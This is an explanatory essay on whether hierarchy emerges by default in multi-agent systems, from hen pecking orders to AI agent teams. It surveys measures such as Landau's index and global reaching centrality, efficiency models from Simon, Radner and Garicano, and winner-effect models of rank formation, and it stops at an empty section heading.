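# Does hierarchy arise by default in complex multi-agent systems?

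## What the claim says, and how hierarchy is measured

A multi-agent system is a set of actors that pursue their own ends and affect one another. Examples include a flock of hens, a firm, a market, and a group of computer programs that exchange messages. In many such systems, a few members lead, outrank or outweigh the rest. Hens peck one another in a settled order, officers command soldiers, and a handful of songs gets most of a year's plays. Writers in several fields have concluded that any large system of interacting agents will end up with some form of hierarchy, whatever its members are made of. In *Why we live in hierarchies*, a survey of quantitative work on the subject, Zafeiris and Vicsek (2017) describe hierarchy as perhaps "the most widespread organizing principle in the Universe". Related ideas include the sociologist Robert Michels's iron law, by which every organisation falls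 under the rule of a few, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's forecast of a single world order.

Zafeiris and Vicsek use "agent" to mean a unit with a purpose, usually a simple one, such as getting the most benefit for the least cost. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The program runs in a loop. It sends the model the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to search the web, run code or edit a file. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything to the model again.

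Connecting AI agents only requires a way for one agent's output to become part of another's input, such as a direct message, a shared chat or a shared folder. Engineers often also let one agent start others, give each a subtask and collect the results. Such a system has a hierarchy from the start because a person built it in. To find out whether hierarchy arises by itself, researchers need to study flat teams, which have no assigned roles and no manager.

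### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that every complex system of agents develops social power, meaning a lasting ability of some members to get others to act against their own inclination, backed by force, control of resources or accepted authority. A single durable exception would refute it. The weak form is that some ordering of the members, such as a ranking, a skewed distribution of attention or a prevailing direction of influence, appears under common conditions. The weak form is far easier to satisfy, since almost any list of unequal numbers is an ordering of some kind, so evidence for it is not enough to establish the strong form.

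Groups of many thousands of animals, such as large flocks of birds and schools of fish, seem to contradict the strong form of the claim. Zafeiris and Vicsek, who are about as sympathetic to the idea as anyone, note that such groups typically show no sign of hierarchy. A defender can answer that a school of fish is not complex in the relevant sense, but that answer is fair only if the definition of "complex" does not already include having leaders. Otherwise the claim is true by definition.

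### Kinds of hierarchy

Zafeiris and Vicsek concede that the word has no compact, precise and widely accepted definition. Several meanings need separate names.

In a nested hierarchy, parts form modules and modules form larger modules, as streets make up districts and districts make up a city. This nesting doesn't determine who commands whom. In a command hierarchy, instructions flow mainly one way, from the agents that give them to the agents that carry them out. In a restaurant kitchen, for example, the head chef calls the orders and the cooks prepare them. A dominance hierarchy is a ranking that results from contests or threats, in which lower-ranked individuals yield, as when one dog in a household backs away from the bowl whenever the other approaches. Prestige is rank that others grant freely, rather than out of fear, because they value someone's skill or knowledge. A neighbour whom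 the whole street asks for advice about roses has prestige.

Concentration means that a few agents hold a large share of attention, links, wealth or influence, whether or not they direct anyone. The handful of songs that get most of the plays is an example. Social power, as above, must rest on something, such as an employer's ability to dismiss people, which can get them to work on a day they would rather spend at home. A heterarchy is an arrangement whose members have no ranks, or have different ranks for different purposes. A couple in which one partner decides about money and the other about holidays is a small heterarchy. The pigeon flock that Zafeiris and Vicsek describe is also a heterarchy by this definition, because the order of precedence at the food differs entirely from the order of leadership in flight, though someone who watched only the feeding would have reported a plain hierarchy.

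These things often occur together, which is why people confuse them. An army is nested (divisions contain smaller units, down to the soldier) and is also a chain of command. A liver is nested too, since it consists of cells, but its relation to them is nothing like command. A popular novelist may hold the attention of ten million readers without having any authority over them, which is concentration without authority. A sergeant with eight recruits has authority without concentration. Attention can turn into power, for instance if the readers begin to vote as the novelist asks, but that is a further step and needs separate evidence.

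Zafeiris and Vicsek distinguish an order hierarchy (any ranking by some value, such as painters by the price of their work), a nested hierarchy, in which modules contain smaller parts, and a flow hierarchy, in which higher levels influence lower ones. They point out that either of the first two can be redrawn as a flow hierarchy by putting arrows between neighbours in the ranking or between a module and its parts. This is useful for measurement, but it makes it easy to mistake a ranking or nesting for a chain of command, because the arrows look like commands even when nobody has given any.

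### What "generic" would require

Hierarchy arises "by default" if it appears across most starting conditions and parameter values without anyone designing it in. To show this, an experiment or model would have to start with agents whose abilities, resources and positions are as equal as the experimenter can make them. It could not assign titles or include a rule that presupposes a leader. The result would also have to hold over a wide range of parameters, because a modeller who tries enough settings can usually find one that produces almost any pattern.

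Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, show how much the last condition matters. In their simulation, simple rule-following agents (not language models) forage in groups of three, breed, and pass their ability on to offspring with random mutations. Mao and Tino varied the initial spread of ability and the size of the mutations. Stable hierarchies emerged reliably only when mutations were large enough, while the initial spread mostly affected how hierarchy first formed. This result is conditional, though they also write in the abstract that simple rules give rise to hierarchy. The rules are also not neutral, because every foraging group must have one "speaker" and abler agents are more likely to get the role.

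A hierarchy should also last. *Gαi2+ vomeronasal neurons govern the initial outcome of an acute social competition* reports contests between mice in a tube, and measures separately how orderly the ranking in each cage was and how far each animal's rank moved over the days of testing. Separate measures are right because a cage can have a perfect order one day and a different perfect order the next.

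The remaining requirement, which casual observers skip most often, is a comparison with chance, because random contests also leave somebody on top. In *Social dominance and cooperation in female vampire bats*, the researchers randomly reversed the directions of the recorded encounters 5,000 times and tested whether the real data were more orderly than the shuffled versions. The simplest case needs no shuffling because its chance level has an exact formula.

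### Landau's index

Landau (1951), in *On Dominance Relations and the Structure of Animal Societies*, wanted a single number for how close a flock of hens comes to a strict pecking order. Suppose that in every pair of animals one dominates the other. Let n be the number of animals and Vᵢ the number of others that animal i beats. The average of the Vᵢ is always (n−1)/2, and the index is

h = 12/(n³−n) × Σ(Vᵢ − (n−1)/2)²

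In words, h is the spread of the win counts around their average, on a scale where a strict order from top to bottom gives 1 and complete equality gives 0. (Exact equality is possible only when n is odd.)

With four animals, the factor in front is 12/60, or 0.2, and the average number of wins is 1.5. If the wins are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the squared differences from 1.5 are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25. They add up to 5, so h is 0.2 × 5, or 1. If the wins are 2, 2, 1 and 1, the squared differences add up to 1, so h is 0.2. This second group must contain a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every pair has a clear winner but no option beats all the others.

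Landau showed that h averages 3/(n+1) when the animals are equal and a coin flip decides each contest. For four animals the average is 0.6, on a scale where 1 is a strict hierarchy. The six contests between them have 64 equally likely combinations of results, and 24 of these produce a strict hierarchy, with wins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. *socialh*, a paper on a software package for ranking animals in a herd, repeats the usual rule of thumb that a value above 0.9 indicates a strongly linear hierarchy. By that rule, 37.5 per cent of groups of four equal animals would count as strongly hierarchical by chance alone.

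The average index expected by chance falls quickly as groups get larger. In Landau's table for six animals, 720 of the 32,768 possible outcomes are strict orders, about 2 per cent, and the average index is 0.43. For 34 animals the chance average is 0.09, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 by Landau's formula. *The effect of boldness on decision-making in barnacle geese is group-size-dependent* reports an index of 0.48 for 34 barnacle geese and calls it moderate. That is moderate compared with 0.9, but it is far above the chance average for a group that size. In a group of four, the same value would be below the chance average. The ranking also predicted which geese won conflicts. When the researchers put pairs of geese in an arena with a small patch of grass, the higher-ranked bird won in 22 of the 23 pairs that came into conflict.

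If members are equal and luck decides each contest, small groups tend to look ranked, but Landau found that the probability of anything near a strict hierarchy approaches zero as the group grows. This is a problem for the view that hierarchy comes with size, because a clear ranking in a large group needs an explanation other than luck. Landau doubted that differences in ability could explain it, since unreasonably small differences would have to be decisive, and suspected that the animals' earlier contests played a part.

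The index requires a known outcome for every pair, but in large groups many pairs never meet. *An improved test of linearity in dominance hierarchies* (de Vries, 1995) found that the standard method at the time, which counted each unknown relationship as half a win for both sides, makes the index systematically too low. The index also doesn't measure how lopsided the contests are. If a hen counts as dominant when she wins most of her encounters with another, h can be 1 both in a flock where the higher-ranked bird always wins and in one where she wins 51 per cent of the time. de Vries, Stevens and Vervaecke (2006) treat steepness, or how lopsided the contests are, as a separate property of a hierarchy.

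### Measuring shares and flows

Concentration needs a different measure, usually the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income. It is the average absolute difference between agents in the quantity being measured, taken over all ordered pairs (including each agent paired with itself), divided by twice the mean. If four agents receive ten messages each, the coefficient is 0. If one of them receives all forty, it is 0.75, the maximum for four agents. The maximum for n agents is (n−1)/n, which approaches 1 in large groups. Chance alone can also raise the coefficient above 0, since forty messages sent at random would seldom split evenly among four agents. Researchers sometimes use both kinds of measure on the same animals. *Social hierarchy position in female mice is associated with plasma corticosterone levels* lists the Gini coefficient of wins and losses and a modified form of Landau's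 index among its six measures.

Neither number measures who influences whom through intermediaries. To measure that, researchers draw the system as a network of arrows. In *Hierarchy measure for complex networks*, Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek (2012) start with the share of the other members that each member can reach by following arrows. They subtract each member's share from the largest share, add up the differences and divide by the number of members less one. They call the result global reaching centrality. It is 1 when a boss has arrows to all the others and they have none of their own, and 0 in a ring, where everyone can reach everyone.

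Mones and colleagues then generated 1,000 networks of each of three types, with 2,000 members in each network. Branching trees averaged 0.997 on the hierarchy measure, and random networks averaged 0.058. Scale-free networks, in which a few members have a very large number of links, averaged 0.127. So a network can have many of its links concentrated in a few members and still have little hierarchy of flow.

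A second flow measure, trophic incoherence, comes from the study of food webs. *How directed is a directed network?* (MacKay, 2020) gives a version that works for any directed network. It assigns each member a level so that every arrow comes as close as possible to rising exactly one level, then averages the squared deviations from one level. *Strong Connectivity in Real Directed Networks* (2022) explains that 0 means all arrows run between adjacent levels in one direction, and 1 means the network has no overall direction, as in a ring. Unlike in the other measures, lower values mean more hierarchy. Mao and Tino use this measure with arrows that record which agents the others accepted as speaker.

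The table shows how much the measures can differ with only four agents. An arrow runs from winner to loser, or from the agent that gives an instruction to the one that receives it. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in wins or outgoing arrows.

| Structure | Landau's h | Gini | Global reaching centrality | Trophic incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pecking order (wins 3, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
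| Near-equal contests (wins 2, 2, 1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.83 |
| One boss, three subordinates | undefined | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Chain of command, each directing the next | undefined | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Ring | undefined | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The strict pecking order gets the maximum score on Landau's index but a middling Gini coefficient. Global reaching centrality is higher for the lone boss than for the chain of command, while trophic incoherence is the same for both. Zafeiris and Vicsek say that whether a star or a layered network is more hierarchical depends on the context and the function. They also describe a measure by Czégel and Palla that gives multi-level pyramids higher scores than either stars or chains.

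### Arising and helping

*On the origins of Hierarchy in Complex Networks* (Corominas-Murtra, Goñi and colleagues, 2013) is the broadest comparison of real networks with chance, and it also bears on why hierarchy exists. It places 125 real networks of 13 classes, from metabolism and food webs to software and social ties, in a space with three coordinates. The first is the fraction of members that belong to no loop. The second reflects how large the loops are and how near the top they sit. The third, treeness, compares the number of routes down the arrows with the number of routes back up. An ideal chain of command, which has many routes down and one route up from any point, has a treeness of 1, while an upside-down tree, like a river system, has a treeness of −1.

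Random networks have a treeness near zero. Most of the real networks lay among the random ones, including metabolic, neural and linguistic networks, some social networks, electronic circuits and software. Gene regulatory networks and food webs did not, which Corominas-Murtra and colleagues attribute to their function. For the other real networks, they suggest that "hierarchical order may be a byproduct of inevitable random fluctuations".

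This supports the weak claim, since any sparse set of arrows has some ordering. It gives little support to the strong claim, because a treeness near zero means there is no pyramid, and many of the arrows stand for chemical reactions or links between words. A network's place among the random networks also doesn't prove that it arose by chance, since circuits landed there too, and engineers design those.

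Zafeiris and Vicsek reason the other way. They argue that because hierarchy is abundant and evolution favours more efficient variants, hierarchy must bring some advantage. If ordering can be a by-product, that inference fails, and whether hierarchy arises is a separate question from whether it helps. For example, traffic jams arise reliably on crowded roads without helping anyone, while air traffic control helps everyone who flies but had to be built by people. A finding that groups with a leader work faster is therefore evidence that leaders are useful. For it to also be evidence that leaders will appear, there must be a process that produces the useful form, such as natural selection, competition between firms, or members noticing the benefit and agreeing to be led.

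## Models in which hierarchy is the efficient design

Most theoretical arguments for hierarchy are that it saves time, connections or the attention of experts. In these models, a task takes more of these resources when all the parts deal with one another directly than when they are arranged in layers. If natural selection, competition or a sensible designer removes the less efficient arrangements, layered ones should remain. The argument is reasonable, but "layered" means different things in different models, and very few of them include an agent that gives orders.

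### The two watchmakers

The best-known argument of this kind is a parable in Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, both make watches of about 1,000 parts and have to stop work whenever a customer phones. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds groups of ten parts that hold together by themselves, joins ten groups into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of those units. When a customer phones, he loses only his work on the group he is assembling.

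Suppose that each time either man adds a part, there is a 1 per cent chance that the phone rings. To get n parts together he must first get n − 1 together and then add one more, and one time in a hundred that last step sends him back to the beginning. Working this through gives the average number of parts he has to place before he completes a run of n:

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

For Tempus, n is 1,000, which gives about 2.3 million placements per watch. For Hora, n is 10, which gives 10.57 placements per run. Each of his watches takes 111 runs (100 small groups, ten larger units and the final assembly), or about 1,170 placements. Tempus therefore needs almost 2,000 times as many. At five seconds a placement, Tempus would take about 134 days without sleep to finish a watch, while Hora would take under an hour and forty minutes.

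Simon's own figure is about 4,000, which is twice the correct value. He multiplied the number of attempts each man needs by the average work per attempt. For Hora he used five parts per attempt, because an interruption comes on average halfway through a ten-part group. But Hora completes nine in ten of his attempts, and each completed group uses all ten parts, so the average is about 9.6. The error doesn't affect Simon's argument, and he tells readers not to take the number seriously.

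What does make a difference is how often the phone rings.

| Chance of interruption at each part | Placements per watch, Tempus | Placements per watch, Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,974 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |

Even without interruptions, Hora has to place 1,110 pieces, because he also has to join the groups. If the phone rings less than about once every 5,000 parts, Tempus, who builds without modules, is faster. The break-even point depends on the number of parts multiplied by the chance of interruption, so for a watch of a million parts it would be roughly one call every five million parts. Larger watches therefore favour hierarchy, provided that unfinished work falls apart when interrupted.

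Simon meant the parable as an account of evolution. The phone calls stand for the chance that a loose cluster of molecules drifts apart, and Hora's groups stand for clusters that happen to be stable. Complex things form much sooner when there are stable stages along the way, and nobody has to plan those stages. Simon used this to explain why nature has so many parts within parts: "Among possible complex forms, hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve." His argument includes a process that would produce the efficient form, which many efficiency arguments lack.

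The process produces only a nested hierarchy. Simon noted that the word "hierarchy" had usually referred to systems in which each part has a boss. He called those "formal hierarchies" and used "hierarchy" for a broader class that includes systems with no subordination. A diamond qualifies, as a hierarchy with an enormous number of parts on one level, and so does nylon, a chain of identical units. It is hard to think of a large object that wouldn't qualify, so we learn very little about who is in charge by finding that complex systems are hierarchies in this sense.

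One of Simon's historical examples supports the same point, perhaps unintentionally, because the modules outlasted the chain of command that had joined them. He writes that when Alexander the Great died, his empire broke up into some of the major units that had composed it rather than disintegrating completely.

### Rooms and cubicles

People also cite Simon's paper for near-decomposability, which concerns how such systems behave once they exist. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms still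 differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Once each room has settled, one temperature per room is enough to describe the rest of the process.

In the short run, each group behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only through their aggregate behaviour. A room's temperature, for example, depends on how warm the next room is overall, regardless of how the temperature varies among its cubicles. Simon thought departmental boundaries work much like the walls between rooms, since most members of an organisation deal with only a few superiors, subordinates and associates.

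That is a better reason to build organisations out of modules than to put somebody in charge of the modules. If the sales department and the warehouse barely affect each other day to day, nobody has to coordinate them daily, and a weekly exchange of totals may be enough. Central direction is most useful where the system is least decomposable, because the modules there keep interfering with one another.

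Simon also suggested that the evidence for hierarchy may be biased. Systems in which everything interacts strongly with everything else are hard to describe and harder to calculate, so if important ones exist, he wrote, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. The world may look hierarchic partly because scientists notice its hierarchic parts more easily. He believed that his evolutionary argument was at least half the truth, and allowed that this bias might be some of the rest.

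### Networks that pay for their connections

Simon had no experiment, but two later studies came closer to one by evolving simulated networks with and without a penalty for connections.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small artificial neural networks. Each network received eight pixels as input and had to report whether both the left and right halves contained a target pattern. More successful networks left more offspring, with random changes to their connections. Success meant accuracy alone in one set of runs, and accuracy combined with few, short connections in another.

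After 25,000 generations, the networks penalised for their links scored 0.42 for modularity, against 0.18 for those selected only for accuracy. The measure compares the number of links inside modules with the number expected by chance. The left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in 56 per cent of runs with the penalty and in none without it. The penalised networks were also slightly more accurate. Clune and colleagues then tried a problem that doesn't divide into halves, because the answer depends on all eight pixels together. The penalty still produced more modular networks, though the effect was smaller.

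Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, asked whether the same cost also causes modules to combine into larger modules. Their main task has eight inputs, each 0 or 1, grouped into four pairs. The first step checks, for each pair, whether both inputs are 1, and outputs 1 if they are. The second step groups the four results into two pairs and checks, for each pair, whether exactly one result is 1. The last step checks whether both of those results are 1. Accuracy depended only on the final answer, so a network could score perfectly without following these steps. Mengistu and colleagues ran evolution 30 times with the cost and 30 times without it, each time with 1,000 networks over 25,000 generations.

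Networks evolved without the cost were about as accurate as those evolved with it, but they tended to mix all the inputs together in the first layer. Networks evolved with the cost solved the small questions first and combined the answers. They reached a solution in fewer generations and scored significantly higher on both modularity and hierarchy. When Mengistu and colleagues moved perfectly accurate networks of both kinds to a related problem, those evolved with the cost adapted faster. In further runs, the researchers kept the cost but penalised modularity. The resulting networks were no more modular than those evolved for accuracy alone, but they were still more hierarchical, so hierarchy here isn't just a side effect of modularity.

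The runs that did not penalize connections matter most for the claim that hierarchy arises by default. The task was hierarchical and a hierarchical solution was always available, but evolution produced one only when connections were penalized.

Penalizing connections may produce hierarchy mostly because networks with few connections tend to be hierarchical. Mengistu and colleagues generated 20,000 random networks, without selecting for performance, for each possible number of connections, from 11 (the fewest that can join all eight inputs to the output) to 58 (the most that fit). Networks with fewer connections tended to score higher on hierarchy, and the evolved networks mostly fell in the same regions as random networks with similar numbers of connections. Selection for fewer connections will therefore push a population towards hierarchy even if hierarchy itself brings no benefit.

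This fits the suggestion by Corominas-Murtra and colleagues that chance may explain the ordering in most real networks. If so, the fair comparison for any organisation is a random network with equally few links, and only hierarchy beyond what that network has needs a special explanation.

Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their experiments is that all the problems were hierarchical, and they leave it to later work to find out how widely the effect extends. They define hierarchy as modules within modules, but their main score is a version of global reaching centrality, which measures the flow of influence. They checked most of the results with Czégel and Palla's measure, but that is also based on influence. Selection also acted on whole networks. A unit in a neural network has no offspring of its own and cannot do well at its neighbours' expense, whereas a hen or an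 employee can. A design's efficiency for the whole therefore tells us less about groups whose members compete.

### Counting links

The argument from connection costs is simpler in the study of organisations. If every pair among 1,000 agents had to stay in touch, each agent would have 999 contacts, and there would be 499,500 links in total (1,000 × 999 / 2). A tree, in which every agent except the top one is linked to one superior, needs only 999 links, the fewest that can connect everyone. If each superior has up to ten subordinates, four levels of one, ten, 100 and 889 agents are enough, and a message from the top reaches anyone in at most three steps.

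The ten in this example is the span of control, the number of others whom one coordinator directs. It matters because other arrangements, such as a star or a chain, also use only 999 links. In a star, no two agents are more than two steps apart, but the central agent has to deal with 999 others. Nobody in a chain has more than two neighbours, but a message takes 999 steps to get from one end to the other. The tree is a compromise between them. Simon argued that people need such a compromise because a person can carry on only one conversation at a time.

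A random network can also connect the agents with few links. If each of the 1,000 agents is linked to ten others chosen at random, the network has 5,000 links, five times as many as the tree but still only about 1 per cent of all pairs. Most pairs of agents are then three or four steps apart, compared with five or six in the tree, where messages have to go up one branch and down another. No agent in the random network has a special position, and none has more than ten contacts. The tree is therefore the better design only if saving 4,000 links is worth the longer routes. It might be for people, who keep up contacts through meetings and phone calls, but messages between AI agents may take far less effort.

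Links can also form a tree without forming a chain of command. Some schools used to announce snow closures by phone tree, in which each family called a few others, and the family that made the first call had no authority over the rest. One could redraw the same tree with any other family at the top, since the links have no direction.

### Managers who add and managers who answer

Economists have tried to explain in more detail what the people in the upper levels do. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, models managers as information processors with limited capacity. In his model, an organisation is more efficient if it needs fewer managers and has a shorter delay between receiving information and carrying out a decision. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* explains that delay matters because a single person, given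 enough time, could do almost any calculation that a group can do. In Radner's basic case, all the data arrive at the same moment, and the delay depends on how the managers divide the work.

A small example shows how this leads to a tree. A firm has to add up 40 sales figures, and a manager can add one number to a running total each minute. One manager working alone needs 40 minutes. Eight managers with five figures each need five minutes, and a boss needs eight more to add up their subtotals, which makes 13 minutes and nine managers. Without the boss, the eight managers can finish in eight minutes. After the first five minutes, four of them each add in a colleague's subtotal, then two of those four do the same, and then one of those two. Twelve managers could finish in seven minutes. Adding more managers could not shorten this further, because a total covers at most one figure after the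 first minute, and the number it covers can at most double each minute after that.

The efficient trees in Radner's model are irregular in this way and don't look much like an ordinary organisation chart. The manager who ends up with the grand total spends five minutes on the same work as everyone else. He takes one report from a colleague with nobody under him and another from a colleague with three people under him. Information flows upwards and nothing flows down. The managers are interchangeable and all want the same sum.

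Addition suits such models because the steps can be done in any order and nobody needs to consult anyone while working. In a survey published a year earlier, Radner acknowledged that research had not yet adequately explained, on economic grounds alone, when to expect firms to be hierarchical.

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) models workers who run into problems, some common and some rare, and who produce something only when they have a solution. Learning to solve a type of problem is expensive, so it is inefficient for every worker to learn to solve the rare ones. A worker who is stuck asks someone else, which takes up that person's time whether or not he knows the answer. Garicano shows that the best organisation in this model is a pyramid. Production workers learn to solve the common problems, a smaller group learns the less common ones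 and answers questions, and still smaller groups above it handle the rest.

Suppose workers can solve nine in ten problems themselves and take the rest to an expert, who needs a fifth of the time a worker spends on one problem to answer each question. One expert can then serve 50 workers (1 / (0.1 × 0.2)). If half the problems were too hard for the workers, the expert could serve only ten. The hierarchy therefore narrows quickly toward the top when hard problems are rare.

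Hierarchy in Garicano's model also depends on workers not knowing whom to ask. A worker who can't tell what kind of problem he has can only try the next level up. If problems came with reliable labels, he would go straight to the right specialist, as someone with toothache goes to a dentist, and there would be specialists but no hierarchy. In the model, easier communication lets each expert serve more workers, but it also makes it worthwhile for workers to learn less and ask more, so they depend more on the experts.

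Of these models, Garicano's has the hierarchy closest to what people mean by the word. Its ranks last, and higher ranks give answers to lower ones. But workers ask for those answers and benefit from them, so in the terms used here the hierarchy is mostly based on prestige. It is a command hierarchy only in the mild sense that advice flows one way.

### When trees congest

Radner's managers and Garicano's workers can do most of their work without talking to colleagues in other branches. When people do need to talk across branches, a tree depends heavily on its top agent. In the tree of 1,000 agents with a span of ten, two agents picked at random belong to different main branches about nine times in ten, and a message between them has to pass through the top. If every agent sends one message an hour, the top agent relays about 900 an hour, or one every four seconds. If that agent breaks down,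 the ten main branches can no longer communicate with each other.

Dodds, Watts and Sabel (2003), in *Information exchange and the robustness of organizational networks*, built a model around these two problems. They object that economists had nearly always assumed that tasks split into independent pieces, and they call Radner's example of adding up numbers "trivially decomposable". They argue that the goals in most modern firms are vague and change during the work, so people constantly have to consult others they aren't connected to on the organization chart.

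Dodds and colleagues' model starts with a six-level tree of about 3,900 members, in which each boss has five subordinates. They then add links between members who are not already boss and subordinate. Depending on the version, the new links join only members who share a boss, only members from different main divisions, only the top member's direct subordinates, or any members at random. Another version, which they call multiscale, adds links at every level but more densely near the top. The members then send one another messages, and each recipient passes a message on to the contact closest to the message's target.

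Multiscale networks coped best overall. Most of the relief from congestion came from the first few thousand added links, about one per member, out of millions of possible pairs. In one comparison, Dodds and colleagues fixed the number of messages a member could process and estimated how large each kind of organisation could grow before somebody became overloaded. The limit was about 1,600 members with extra links at random, 1,800 with extra links inside teams, 5,500 with links among the top member's subordinates, and 9,300 with the multiscale pattern. Multiscale networks also held together well when Dodds and colleagues removed members from the top down. The example they plot began to disintegrate only after it had lost four of its six levels.

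A pure tree was the best design only when nobody needed to send messages and nobody broke down. If people needed to talk only to members of their own team, all the designs were equally good at avoiding congestion, and the extra links were a waste. How far efficiency favours a strict hierarchy therefore depends on the task, particularly on how often the pieces of work affect one another.

The study by Dodds and colleagues is a good argument against strict trees but a weaker one against hierarchy. They show that a tree with cross-links performs better than a tree without them, but they don't compare either with an organisation that has no tree. Every network in the study keeps its original tree, and members rely on it to find one another, since anyone who doesn't know where a message should go passes it up to their boss. Dodds and colleagues also built the chain of command into the model from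 the start, so its presence at the end isn't evidence that it would arise on its own.

### From a coordinator to a ruler

A model without conflicting preferences cannot produce social power, however many layers it has, because nobody in it has to obey anyone against their will. In these models, Hora's subassemblies are watch parts with no preferences, and Radner's managers don't disagree about the sum they are computing.

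The models also leave almost entirely open who should hold the top position. Radner's managers could swap positions daily without slowing the organisation, so rotating the coordinating posts would be as efficient as having a permanent boss. Garicano does give a reason for lasting roles, because expertise takes time to acquire and training everyone for the top would be wasteful. But this only justifies lasting differences in knowledge, and it gives experts no power over workers who disagree with them.

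An efficient tree can still make a ruler possible. An agent who relays 900 of every 1,000 messages can delay them, alter them or ask for something in return. It can exploit this only if it has aims of its own and the others cannot bypass it. The cross-links that Dodds and colleagues added to prevent congestion would also let agents bypass it. But those links are densest near the top, so they would help senior members bypass the head of the organisation more than they would help the lowest rank bypass its superiors. A useful coordinator can become a lasting ruler only if something keeps the same agent in the position and makes the others put up with it. Explaining that requires a model of how agents gain and lose rank.

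## Models in which rank grows from small advantages, useful or not

In a second family of models, a small lead makes the next gain more likely, so members who start out identical become unequal, even if the group works no better as a result. Most of these models also include something that shrinks old leads. Whether a lasting ranking forms depends on which effect is stronger.

### Why ability is not enough

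Landau's doubts about ability came from a calculation in which he gave every hen an ability, made the abler hen of any pair more likely to dominate, and worked out how close the flock would come to a strict pecking order. The result depends on how well ability predicts success, so he used data from Collias, who had staged 200 fights between hens. Of the four traits Collias correlated with winning, comb size was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.593, and a hen's rank in her own flock was the worst, at 0.262.

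With a correlation of 0.593, Landau's formula gives an average index of 0.34 in a very large flock and about 0.52 in a flock of ten. Real flocks score much higher. In a typical flock of ten that he cites, three hens tied at the top with eight wins each and the other seven formed a linear order below them, which gives an index of 0.975. For a large flock to average even 0.9, the correlation would have to be about 0.95, and hardly any trait predicts the result of a fight that well. Combining several unrelated traits makes a high index even harder to reach in Landau's model, because a hen with a large comb may also be light, so her advantages and disadvantages partly cancel out.

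In a second paper in the same year, Landau let a hen's existing rank affect her later contests. A general reluctance to overturn settled relationships made no difference to the long-run structure. If a hen's chance of dominating another rose in proportion to her score, the number of hens she already dominated, the flock moved slightly towards a strict order, but the effect was negligible in large flocks. A strict order became the only stable structure when no hen ever challenged another whose score was two or more above her own, or when such challenges always failed.

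Under that rule, a hen in a strict order can overthrow only her immediate superior, because each hen's score is one above the score of the hen below. If she succeeds, the two exchange scores and the flock is again in a strict order. The order can therefore last for years while individual hens rise and fall within it.

So past success can produce the rankings that ability can't, but only if its effect is strong enough. Landau, however, assumed the restriction in his rule. A better explanation would show how it develops from the fights themselves.

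### Two agents with a memory

Rank could grow from small advantages through winner and loser effects, in which winning a contest raises the chance of winning the next one and losing lowers it. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1996) built a model around these effects in *Mathematical model of self-organizing hierarchies in animal societies*. The model followed work on paper wasps in which a wasp's tendency to dominate rose with the share of its earlier fights it had won.

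The simplest version has two identical agents, each with a strength that starts at zero. They fight λ times a day on average. The winner's strength goes up by one and the loser's goes down by one. Between fights, both strengths fade towards zero at a rate μ, so if μ is 0.1, an agent loses about a tenth of whatever strength it has each day. If the gap between them is D, the stronger agent wins with probability

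1 / (1 + e^(−ηD))

The number η sets how strongly the odds depend on the gap. If η is zero, both agents are equally likely to win a fight, and if it is very large, the stronger agent nearly always wins.

Suppose luck has opened a small gap. For small D, the formula gives the stronger agent a winning chance of about 1/2 + ηD/4. A win widens the gap by two and a loss narrows it by two, so on average a fight adds

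2 × (1/2 + ηD/4) − 2 × (1/2 − ηD/4) = ηD

With λ fights a day, fighting adds ληD to the gap each day, while fading removes μD. The gap therefore changes at an average rate of

(λη − μ) × D

If λη is below μ, small gaps close, so equality is stable. If it is above μ, any small gap grows. The growth eventually stops because the stronger agent can at most win every fight, while the amount lost to fading keeps rising with the gap.

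The table shows where the gap settles if μ and η are both 0.1, so that the threshold is one fight a day.

| Fights per day | Final gap in strength | Stronger agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 26 | 93% |
| 2 | 38 | 98% |
| 3 | 60 | 99.7% |

These are averages, and in any single run chance keeps creating gaps both below and above the threshold. But the outcome changes rapidly as fights become more frequent. Two agents who fight nine times in ten days remain equals, while if they fight twice a day, one of them almost always wins. The agents start out identical, so nothing about them determines which one. *Opinion Dynamics and Sociophysics (2007)* describes hierarchy in this model as "purely accidental, without any merit".

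In a larger group, each agent needs up to twice as many fights as in a pair for equality to break down. With two agents, if one is a point above the average, the other is a point below, so the gap is two. In a large group, an agent a point above the average mostly meets opponents near the average, so the gap is about one and the odds shift half as much. Lacasa and Luque, in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, derive a threshold that reduces to λη = 2μ(N − 1)/N for N agents when fading is slow and wins and losses count equally. Miyaguchi, Miki and Hamada (2020), in *A piecewise linear model of self-organized hierarchy formation*, get the same dependence on N with a simplified formula for the odds.

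In this model, more frequent fighting destabilizes equality, but larger group size alone does not. If every agent has the same number of fights a day, adding members makes equality slightly more stable. Agents in larger groups may fight more often, however, if those groups are also more crowded.

### The published model and its repairs

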